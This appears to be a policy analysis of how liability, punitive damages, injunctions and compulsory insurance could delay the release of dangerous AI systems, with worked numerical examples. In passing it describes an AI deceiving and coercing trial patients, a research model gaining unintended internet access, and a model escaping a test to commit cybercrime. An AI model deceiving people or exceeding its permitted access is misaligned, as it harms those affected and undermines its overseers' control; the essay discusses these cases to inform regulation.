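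The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose a $1 check on each job cuts the expected harm to strangers from $6 to $2. A court would expect the company to run the check, and the company would do so under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence it then owes nothing, so it accepts any job that earns more than $1. Under strict liability it also pays for the remaining $2 of expected harm, so it accepts only jobs that earn more than $3. Under negligence the company would therefore accept a job that earns $2, gaining $1 while strangers lose an expected $2, for a combined loss of $1.

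Liability changes the decision to release most when the people at risk are third parties. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, so the seller bears some of the cost even without being liable. A stranger whose bank account an agent might empty has no such influence on the price, because they aren't buying the product.

Strict liability can delay the release of even a carefully built system, because the release date is part of the activity level. Negligence causes delay mainly when the required care takes time, such as three months of tests. Shavell also shows that courts applying negligence should usually demand more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, because the extra expense discourages some of the excess activity. In a footnote, he mentions the option of keeping negligence and taxing the activity. For AI, that could mean a monthly fee while a risky system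 is available.

The paper's analysis of accidents that victims could help prevent complicates the argument that liability buys time. If strict liability compensated victims in full whatever they did, they would have no reason to protect themselves, and a bank that could recover every stolen dollar from a developer would spend less on security. Courts can refuse damages to victims who neglect ordinary precautions, which would keep the bank taking them. But the bank could still connect more of its systems to the internet than it should, because someone else would bear the loss. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives, since that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

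### When a company would release

An invented example shows how long a delay might last. A careful company has a system ready that would earn $10m of profit a month. Any month it waits is lost for good, because a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date. Released today, the system would do $16m of expected harm a month to third parties. That figure halves every six months as banks, hospitals and software companies improve their defences, so after t months it is

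h(t) = 16 × 2^(−t/6)

A company that pays for all the harm loses money by releasing while h(t) is above 10. It releases when the two are equal:

2^(t/6) = 16/10 = 1.6

t = 6 × log₂(1.6) = 6 × 0.678 ≈ 4.1 months

At that point the system is still expected to cause $10m of harm a month, but that figure keeps falling and the company makes money from then on. Small changes in the damages the company expects to pay can eliminate the delay.

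| What the company expects | Damages for the first month, as the company values them | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| To pay for all the harm, straight away | $16m | 4.1 months |
| To pay for half of it | $8m | None |
| To pay nothing, having met the negligence standard | $0 | None |
| To pay for all of it, five years later | $16m ÷ 1.15⁵ ≈ $8m | None |

The last row assumes that the company discounts future money at 15% a year, so a dollar due in five years is worth about 50 cents today.

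More generally, if the company expects to pay a share s of the harm, it waits only if s is above 62.5%, and then for 6 × log₂(1.6 × s) months. Several modest reductions in s can together shorten the wait considerably. Suppose the company expects victims to recover 80% of their losses, and values those payments at 80% of face value because they come late. Then s is 80% × 80% = 64%, and the company would wait six days.

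Partial payment shortens the delay by a much smaller proportion when a capability is far more dangerous than it is profitable. If expected harm started at $160m a month, a company paying in full would wait 24 months, and one paying half would still wait 18. Each halving of the expected payment takes six months off the wait, because the harm takes six months to halve. Liability therefore delays the most dangerous capabilities longest, provided that the company could pay such sums (the next section covers limited assets). A company that has met a negligence standard releases immediately in either case.

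The example also assumes that the company knows the risk. An optimistic developer that estimates the harm at $8m a month would release immediately even if it expected to pay every claim, and would learn of its mistake from the lawsuits.

### The cost of coming second

The first company to release may win customers who never leave. To see how large this advantage has to be, compare what the company gains and loses over the 4.1 months. It avoids damages of

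16 × (6 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/1.6) ≈ $52m

and gives up 4.1 × $10m ≈ $41m of profit. Waiting is therefore worth about $11m. If the company would lose a first-mover advantage worth more than that by waiting, it releases at once.

A smaller prize can still shorten the delay. Suppose two identical companies are both fully liable, and whichever releases first gains an extra $5m. Each would like to wait 4.1 months, but would rather release slightly earlier than lose the $5m to the other. Each therefore keeps moving its release ahead of the other's until releasing first is no better than releasing second at 4.1 months, which happens at about 1.3 months. For the capability that initially causes $160m of harm a month, the prize would have to exceed about $1 billion to remove the delay.

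An agreement to wait would solve this problem. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that several chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. But competition law limits what rivals can agree on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Liability doesn't require an agreement, because it gives every company within a court's reach the same reason to wait.

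### How late the damages come

Five years is a realistic time between harm and payment in a contested case. The blasting cases described earlier took about that long or longer, and a few disputes last for decades.

| Case | From harm to outcome | Time | Value of $1 at the start, discounted at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death in February 2024; agreement to settle in January 2026 | Nearly 2 years | 77 cents |
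| The Dyers' basement in Maine | Blasting from September 2004; top court's ruling in 2009, with no damages yet | About 5 years | 50 cents |
| The Brooklyn garage | Explosion in November 1962; top court's ruling in 1969 | Over 6 years | 40 cents |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | Spill in March 1989; Supreme Court ruling on punitive damages in 2008 | 19 years | 7 cents |

These cases are atypical, because most claims settle without reaching a high court. *Garcia* is probably a better guide to those claims. But the first lawsuits over a new kind of AI harm are the most likely to raise unsettled legal questions that go to appeal, so the lag may be longest when a capability is new.

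In the release example, which uses a discount rate of 15% a year, the company would not delay release if it paid damages more than about 3.4 years after the harm. The discount rate matters as much as the lag. At 5% a year, damages paid after five years would still be worth $12.5m a month to the company at the start, and it would delay release by about two months. A young company that needs cash to keep up with its rivals is likely to discount the future much more steeply than an old one with large reserves.

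A lawsuit can harm a company well before the court awards damages. The company must pay lawyers from the first month, a court may order it to disclose embarrassing documents, and accounting rules generally make a listed company record a loss once it is probable and can be estimated. Courts can also add interest for the years before judgment, which would cancel the effect of the delay if the rate were as high as the company's discount rate. All of this supports van der Merwe and colleagues' point that the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour long before a judge rules. But most of these costs arise only after a company has released a system and hurt somebody, so they affect the release date only if its managers expect them.

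### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the example, harm falls only because time passes. Economists who have modelled the release of AI reach different conclusions depending on how they assume people learn about its dangers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each adopt a powerful new technology, while society learns over time whether it is dangerous. In the model, the best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a wrong decision would do more harm and so it is worth waiting for more information.

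Companies do not follow this path when they do not bear all the damage they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* says the pair prefer to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. A uniform tax would charge an AI tutor the same as an AI system that controls a power station. Strict liability would adjust better to each sector, because a company would pay more where its systems did more harm, but it would cover only the kinds of harm that people can sue over.

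In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions the assumption that people learn by waiting. Regulators may instead learn about harms only when people use AI in the real world. In that case, waiting teaches them nothing, and adopting AI sooner is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for early adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

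This argument is strong for chatbots in schools but weaker for a system that could help someone attack a hospital network, because defenders can learn a lot from private tests and the first real attack may do irreversible damage. Gans does not recommend giving everything to everyone either, and in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

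To adapt the release example to this view, suppose the harm stays at $16m a month however long the company waits, because the flaws appear only in use. A company liable in full would never release to everyone at once, since it would lose $6m a month. But it could begin with a tenth of its customers, earning $1m a month and paying $1.6m in damages. Over six months it would lose $3.6m. If the company learned enough from the trial to halve the harm, a full release would then earn $10m a month and cause $8m of harm.

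Suppose finding and fixing the flaws takes six months however many people use the system. Releasing to every customer at once would reveal the same flaws but cost the company $36m instead of $3.6m, so under full liability it would choose the staged release without a regulator requiring it. If it expected to pay only half of the damages, it would release to everyone on the first day, because it would make $2m a month even before fixing any flaws. A company that publishes an open-weight model can't stage its release this way.

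Regulators often will not know how developers learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across possible learning processes. They find that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on a developer's experimentation, achieves this. The policy works because it barely distorts the developer's own decision to stop. If the developer is pessimistic enough to want to abandon the technology, the regulator would want the same. The hard limit resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product on a small scale under supervision.

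### Why a bill for the harm may not be enough

For harm that falls on other people, economists usually propose a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm. Strict liability is similar, except that the company pays after the harm occurs and the victims receive the money. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing would by itself lead to the best outcome when people are very uncertain about an algorithm's effects. If testing is cheap, compulsory tests combined with developer liability come close to that outcome, even when that liability is limited.

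Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in a later version of the paper. They point out that developers and regulators may disagree about how risky a system is, and that a regulator cannot see what a developer believes, so Pigouvian taxes fail to produce the ideal result. To achieve the best outcome for society in their model, the regulator should instead choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the evidence from any trial to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

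Their objection to taxes also applies to liability as a way to buy time. The developer that believed the harm was $8m a month would release too soon under strict liability, unless the threat of a lawsuit made it investigate. A compulsory trial would give it the evidence whether or not it wanted to look. But the regulator needs enough skill to judge the results, and staff who are too cautious or too close to the industry could make the wrong decision for every developer at once.

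Liability performs better in other models. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing technologies with uncertain harms and finds that paying for harm afterwards works better than restricting research beforehand in many scenarios. The better approach depends heavily on the size of the possible harm relative to the benefit. Chen et al. study products that contain AI and carry some risk of extreme harm. They find that a well-designed liability rule can lead to the right amount of autonomy and of general AI safety research, but is not enough when companies could do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk. Direct limits on that risk can then work better.

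Together, the models support liability for harms that are moderate, frequent and possible to learn from. They give much less reason to rely on liability alone for catastrophes, where a single mistaken release could do more harm than the company could pay for.

### Injunctions

A court can also stop a release directly by issuing an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction binds a company however much profit the company expects to make. It is not algorithmic liability as defined here, since nobody has to pay damages, but people can seek it in the same lawsuits.

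On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants seek an injunction but not damages. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits allege are unlawful. Two are developing AI systems that improve themselves and pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control.

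The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies. They say they had to take resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one may succeed. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with the health or comfort of the community.

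It will be harder to persuade a judge to halt most of an industry. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbours, but refused to close the $45 million plant over permanent damage it estimated at $185,000. The court let the plant keep operating if it paid the neighbours for that damage. The nonprofits could answer that the harm they fear far exceeds the value of the models. But they would be asking the judge to act on a prediction, whereas the cement dust had already fallen on the neighbours' land.

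A narrower order is more plausible. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September, so the two sides spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear it. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, which *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes as a ban on new models without outside oversight. The judge had still not ruled on this urgent request in mid-November, more than six weeks later.

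OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that autumn, but not because of the motion. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, note that the company had already announced the pause. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused after a research model gained limited internet access, and that the pause ended on 1 October.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. There is no agreed way to prove this, so such an order could last a long time. The same consumer-protection strategy won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), but it has not yet led a court to delay an AI model.

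### Settlements and customers

A settlement can restrict a company in ways that damages would not. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI under an Illinois privacy law in May 2020. In a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database of faces to most private businesses across the United States. Similarly, a developer facing hundreds of claims might agree to release its next model to a few vetted customers first, in return for a smaller payment. But claimants who need money have little reason to use their bargaining power to protect strangers, so such terms are more likely when a state or a campaigning organisation sues. The terms also bind only the company that signs the settlement.

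Customers could delay a release by refusing to take on the risk of using a system. Suppose that in the release example the most cautious customers, mainly banks and hospitals, decline to buy until the system is safer. They would have accounted for $4m of the monthly profit but only $1m of the harm, because they supervise the system well. The company is left with $6m of profit and $15m of harm. If it is fully liable, it now waits 6 × log₂(15/6), or about 7.9 months. If it is not liable, it releases at once to the remaining, less cautious customers.

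The company could also win back cautious customers by promising to cover their losses. In 2023, when business customers worried that Microsoft's AI assistants might infringe copyright, Microsoft kept selling them and offered to defend customers in court and pay any damages. Such an indemnity moves the cost back to the company that controls the release, which helps deterrence, but it covers only claims against customers.

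### When useful systems wait too

The release example counted the company's profit but not what other people gain. Suppose the system also benefits users and the public by $8m a month that the company cannot charge for. Releasing it immediately would then do $18m of good and $16m of harm a month, but a fully liable company would still wait 4.1 months. The delay would leave society as a whole about $21m worse off. Shavell's taxi firms avoid this problem by raising their fares, because passengers who value the ride will pay the extra. A developer can do the same with paying customers, but not with people who use a free version or who benefit from a medicine that someone else discovered with the model.

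Liability can also delay a system that is safer than what it replaces. If autonomous lorries did $16m of harm a month and human drivers did $20m, replacing the drivers would prevent $4m of harm a month. Under strict liability the developer would pay the $16m. But if the drivers are liable only for negligence, their employers pay for few of the existing accidents, so they will not pay much extra for lorries that prevent them. The safer lorries may therefore be released later than they should be. Strict liability for both would remove this distortion, since employers would then save $20m a month in damages by switching.

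The release date also depends on whether the company can separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. Suppose that $15m of the original $16m in harm comes from the system's hacking ability, which earns only $1m a month, while everything else earns $9m and does $1m of harm. A company that can remove the hacking ability will release the rest immediately. It will hold back the hacking ability for 6 × log₂(15), or about 23 months, because the revenue from hacking alone must now cover the harm from hacking. But if users can easily get round the restriction, the company has to treat the system as one product again. It then releases everything after 4.1 months, which delays the harmless uses and makes the hacking ability public 19 months sooner.

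## Whether the damages could be paid

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages weakens when the possible harm far exceeds its assets. Someone who cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that a person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like one for $30,000.

### What a developer expects to pay for a disaster

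Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1bn a year

The developer has $20bn in assets and would lose all of it. Its own expected loss is

0.1% × $20bn = $20m a year

which is 2% of the harm. A company that pays such a small share would delay a release only if the expected harm were more than fifty times its profit.

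The developer would also spend too little on safety. A safeguard that halves the chance of the disaster is worth $500m a year to society but only $10m to the developer, so the developer would refuse to pay $15m for it. A safeguard that shrinks the disaster from $1 trillion to $100bn is worth $900m a year to everyone else but nothing to the developer, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Weil writes in Noema that a company in that position has no further reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

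Negligence can give a developer that couldn't pay the full damages a stronger incentive to buy safeguards than strict liability does. Suppose courts regard the $15m safeguard as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that buys it owes nothing after a disaster, so it spends $15m to avoid an expected loss of $20m. Under strict liability, the safeguard only reduces the expected loss from $20m to $10m, so the developer doesn't buy it. Shavell proves that negligence has this advantage generally for companies with limited assets. But the advantage applies to safety spending, not to delay.

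The larger the disaster, the fewer AI companies could pay the damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20bn, roughly the most cover that any company can buy from commercial insurers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.) Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, with yearly revenue of about $30m and $100m, could not. To pay, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money from investors just after the disaster.

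Those figures date from mid-2025, and both companies' finances have changed since. Trout concluded that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. But the $20bn test reflects what insurers can cover, and a disaster could cost far more. Every company on the list would fall short if damages reached $1 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5bn copyright settlement.

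### Charging for the disaster in smaller cases

A bankrupt developer could not pay $1 trillion in damages for a disaster, but people can collect damages for smaller harms that the same flaw causes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in those smaller cases to make developers pay in advance for a possible disaster. Courts add punitive damages to compensation for the claimant's actual loss, normally as a punishment.

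Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into joining, and they fall ill. These patients can sue for their injuries. But the developer presumably believed the system was safe, and the same mistake about a system with more ambitious goals might have killed far more people. Weil would make the developer pay damages for that risk as well as for the injuries.

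Suppose cases like this have a 1% chance of occurring each year, and a $1 trillion disaster has a chance of 0.01%. The disaster's expected cost is then $100m a year. If each payable case carries an extra sum P, the developer expects to pay 1% × P a year, so P has to satisfy

1% × P = 0.01% × $1 trillion

P = $100m ÷ 1% = $10bn

A developer with $20bn could pay that. Its expected payment would be $100m a year, fifty times the $2m it would otherwise expect to lose in the disaster itself.

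The method stops working if the disaster is too likely compared with the smaller cases. With a 0.1% chance of disaster, as in the earlier example, P would be $100bn and the developer would be judgment-proof again. If the disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm and the developer has $20bn, the smaller cases have to be at least fifty times as likely as the disaster for the developer to be able to pay.

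One incident may injure many people, and some incidents reveal more about the risk of disaster than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil therefore gives a formula for each claimant's share:

S = N × (c / C) × (e / E)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. The claimant's loss is c, and C is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The elasticity e measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and E is the average of e across all payable harms. In the example, N is $100m. If each payable case does $50m of harm, C is 1% of that, or $0.5m, and c / C is 100. An average case therefore carries $10bn, as before, and a case with half the average elasticity carries $5bn.

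A court would have to estimate C carefully. Weil suggests using the harm the system has actually done, since the developer would probably withdraw the system after the first incident. But if that harm is a single $50m case, c / C is 1 and the punitive damages fall to $100m. The developer would then face a 1% chance each year of paying $100m, an expected cost of $1m a year, which is a hundredth of what the argument requires.

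The formula also has to discourage developers from preventing only the small incidents and leaving the large risk alone. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and gives it as the reason for including the elasticities. C also helps, because if the developer halved the chance of payable cases without reducing the risk of disaster, each remaining case would carry $20bn and the developer would save nothing. But if it prevented all the payable cases, it would never pay anything.

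### Obstacles to punitive damages

Some disasters may happen without smaller, similar incidents beforehand. For example, a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen might do no similar harm until someone releases the pathogen. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if warning incidents are unlikely.

After a warning incident, a jury has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. The jury would decide what risk the developer should have seen when it trained and released the system. If one expert put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, the punitive damages could be anywhere from $100m to $10bn.

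Weil argues that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because a developer responds to the average award it expects. That is true only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10bn, but one jury in ten awards $100bn and the others award nothing. The average award is still $10bn, but a developer with $20bn would expect to pay only $2bn. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such a noisy signal might lead companies to spend money on better lawyers instead of safety.

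American law is a further obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, whereas Weil wants them awarded for risk even when neither is present. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the claimant's loss would be acceptable. In the $50m case, Weil's award would be 200 times the loss, whereas an award of nine times the loss would be only $450m. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's damages would depend mainly on harm to such people, and on harm that never occurred. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the constitutional limits.

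### How compulsory insurance would work

Insurance can make a developer pay for a risk before anyone is hurt. For example, if a law required $10bn of liability cover to release a model with strong hacking abilities, the developer would have to buy that cover before release. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

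If the insurer thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year of having to pay the full $10bn, its expected payout is $50m a year, and it will charge a higher premium than that to cover its costs and the chance that its estimate is too low. The developer pays the premium straight away, so it cannot discount the cost as it would discount damages five years in the future. An overconfident developer also pays according to the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

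The insurer then attaches conditions. It might make the developer pay the first $500m of any claim, or require it to check users' identities. It might also offer a lower premium if only security firms get access for the first six months, which would directly delay wider access.

The insurer has to inspect the system to know whether the developer keeps to the conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeated technical tests, because customers often answer questionnaires wrongly and an AI system's abilities can change within a month. Testers might try to write prompts that get a model past its safeguards, or feed false data to one agent in a group to see whether the others spread the error.

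If the results are bad enough, the insurer refuses to sell a policy and the developer cannot legally release the model. A refusal would come before the harm, and it could delay a release even if the developer expected to earn far more than it would ever pay in damages. However, this arrangement would give private insurers something close to the power to license AI models. They might refuse a safe model only because they had no data about it, or approve a dangerous one to get more business.

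In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful. If insurers can see how careful their customers are and set prices accordingly, customers take the right amount of care. If insurers cannot see this, customers with full cover take less care than they would without insurance, because they no longer risk their own assets. For example, an electricity company with $200m might have to buy $1bn of cover for a nuclear plant. It might then skip extra inspections or staff training if its insurer couldn't tell, whereas without insurance it would risk losing its own $200m.

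Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either requirement can keep out companies that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate. In an example from the 1986 paper, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but its expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring $2m in assets would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000.

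Insurance also covers far less than $1 trillion. If the developer in the first example bought $20bn of cover, it would pay a premium of about $20m a year in addition to the $20m it already expected to lose, so it would bear 4% of the expected harm instead of 2%. The insurer could not lose more than $20bn either, so it would have no financial reason to worry more about a $1 trillion disaster than a $20bn one. For the largest risks, insurers' inspections and refusals to provide cover could therefore cause much more delay than the price of cover.

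### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has combined compulsory insurance with limited liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe three layers of cover for a serious accident. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500m, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13bn or so, and the government covers the third layer. European countries have a similar arrangement under the Paris Convention, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes as at least €700m from private insurance, €500m from the national government and €300m from the member states together.

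Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making an AI developer strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else could be sued for them, so an insurer would not have to cover the same accident under separate policies for the developer, a cloud company and a deployer. The developer's liability would have an upper limit, and it would have to carry insurance up to that limit.

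Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a legal limit on damages would not necessarily favour them. If the law set the limit well above a developer's assets and made it buy insurance for the difference, the developer would pay for more of the risk than it does now. Trout suggests that a limit much above $200bn would only reduce developers' activity, without making them more careful. Trout counts this as a drawback, but less activity includes later releases, which people who want more time to build defences are hoping for. A limit of $200bn would also be hard to insure, since it is ten times Trout's later estimate of what insurers can cover.

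The inspections are the most promising part of the nuclear model. Specialised engineers inspect plants for American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the liability cover. It has no competitors in that business, so it can recommend costly improvements without losing customers to a laxer insurer. Many operators also belong to a customer-owned insurer that requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

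The price of the government's cover was much less useful. The government charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce the fee by running a plant more safely.

The history also gives little support to the idea that insurance would give society time to build defences. Electricity companies refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses, and the Price-Anderson Act helped persuade them to build. A similar law for AI could bring forward releases that developers currently consider too risky. It could also weaken deployers' incentives, because victims could not sue a company that removed a model's safeguards, and the company would pay nothing unless the developer could recover the money from it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident, which is harder to settle than whether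 a reactor has leaked radiation.

### When insurers make their customers safer

In the 2025 paper, Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, given that it also makes policyholders less worried about causing harm. This requires that policyholders have an incentive, not shared by the insurer, to take too little care, and that the insurer can change their behaviour. Trout thinks both conditions are most likely to hold for rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. Companies already lose customers when their products fail often, but they do not lose customers over the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened.

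Frontier AI companies take too little care about such accidents for several reasons besides a lack of assets. They are racing for customers, and often have overconfident founders. Each also hopes to benefit from safety research that someone else pays for. A single insurer that covered all of them could pay for the research itself and keep the savings from every accident it prevented. Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, and argues against a broad requirement that would mostly cover small, routine claims. The insurance would come from one specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear its own risk.

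The proposal is plausible for accidents such as a model escaping during a test and committing cybercrimes, an example Trout gave months before the Hugging Face break-in. It is less useful against deliberate misuse, because an insurer cannot inspect the criminals. Trout relies mainly on economic theory and does not estimate how much harm insurers would prevent. There is some practical evidence from environmental damage. For example, Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling as showing that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

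Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws lessons from cybersecurity. Sceptics of regulation by insurance say insurers often underprice risks to win customers and fail to cooperate with one another. Some insurers encourage customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often take charge after a cyberattack and discourage written reports, which a claimant might obtain and use in court. The insurer and other possible victims then learn little about which precautions would have stopped the attack.

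Trout answers that liability without fault leaves lawyers less to argue about. This would help, although a company could still hide evidence that its system had caused the harm. Cyber insurance is probably the better guide to what will happen with deployers, since thousands of businesses buy policies from competing insurers. The few companies that develop frontier models are more like nuclear operators, but they have no common insurer, and Trout does not expect one to appear without a law.

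### What insurers sell and exclude now

Most insurance coverage for AI harm is unintentional. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent coverage", meaning older policies that do not mention AI but might have to pay for harm it causes. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour, so insurers have been adding AI exclusions. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that these exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers have not checked their policies.

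*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) catalogues 26 types of policy and exclusion. The table lists some of them, based on what insurers have announced or filed with regulators, which may differ from what they would pay on a claim.

| Insurer | Position on AI losses | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers that use Verisk's standard forms | Can exclude them | Since January 2026, the forms have let any of them remove generative AI from general liability cover |
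| W. R. Berkley | Excludes them | An "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability, among others |
| AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia | Have filed exclusions | The wording varies and is not always public |
| AIUC | Sells cover | Up to $50m for harm by AI agents, linked to an audit |
| Armilla, with Chaucer and Axis | Sells cover | Up to $25m for AI liability |
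| Munich Re | Sells cover | Backs a company's guarantee that its model will perform as promised |
| Coalition | Sells cover | AI losses within cyber policies, and help with responding to deepfakes |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Sells cover | AI liability for small businesses |

A property manager whose professional policy had an absolute AI exclusion would probably have to pay for its AI agent's mistakes itself. It might therefore keep a $5,000 cap on the agent's payments when it would otherwise have raised the cap. Exclusions can make deployers more cautious in this way, but they don't help compensate a victim if the deployer has no money, and they affect an agent that pays invoices as much as a dangerous one. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats slower adoption of AI as a problem for the government to fix.

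Even the largest of these policies would cover 0.005% of a $1 trillion disaster. Trout (2025) adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe. A law requiring $10bn of cover today would therefore stop almost every release it applied to, however safe the model was, unless insurers quickly offered much more cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

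Insurers worry most that many customers will claim at once. They can insure thousands of houses because the houses rarely all burn down in the same year. But three companies supply over 80% of the foundation models that businesses use, so one faulty update could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this risk across an insurer's customers.

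### Guarantee funds

A guarantee fund pays victims when the person responsible cannot. New Jersey has one for people injured by drivers who cannot pay, and motor insurers contribute to it. An AI fund could compensate people quickly after a disaster, but its effect on release dates would depend on how it raised the money.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Effect on a developer's reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
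| Fund with equal contributions | Every developer, in advance | None, because waiting does not reduce the contribution |
| Fund with fees based on risk | Each developer, in advance | Strong, if the fee falls when the developer waits |
| Shared liability | The other developers, after a disaster | Weak for the developer that takes the risk, but its rivals have a reason to object |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who lose their money in a disaster | Some, because a riskier developer has to offer investors more interest |

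Shared liability would work like the second layer of nuclear cover. Suppose a developer causes $100bn of harm and can pay $20bn. If eight rivals had to split the rest, each would owe $10bn, so they would all want to inspect one another's models before release. But they would also have an excuse to hold back a competitor, and somebody else's mistake could bankrupt a small developer.

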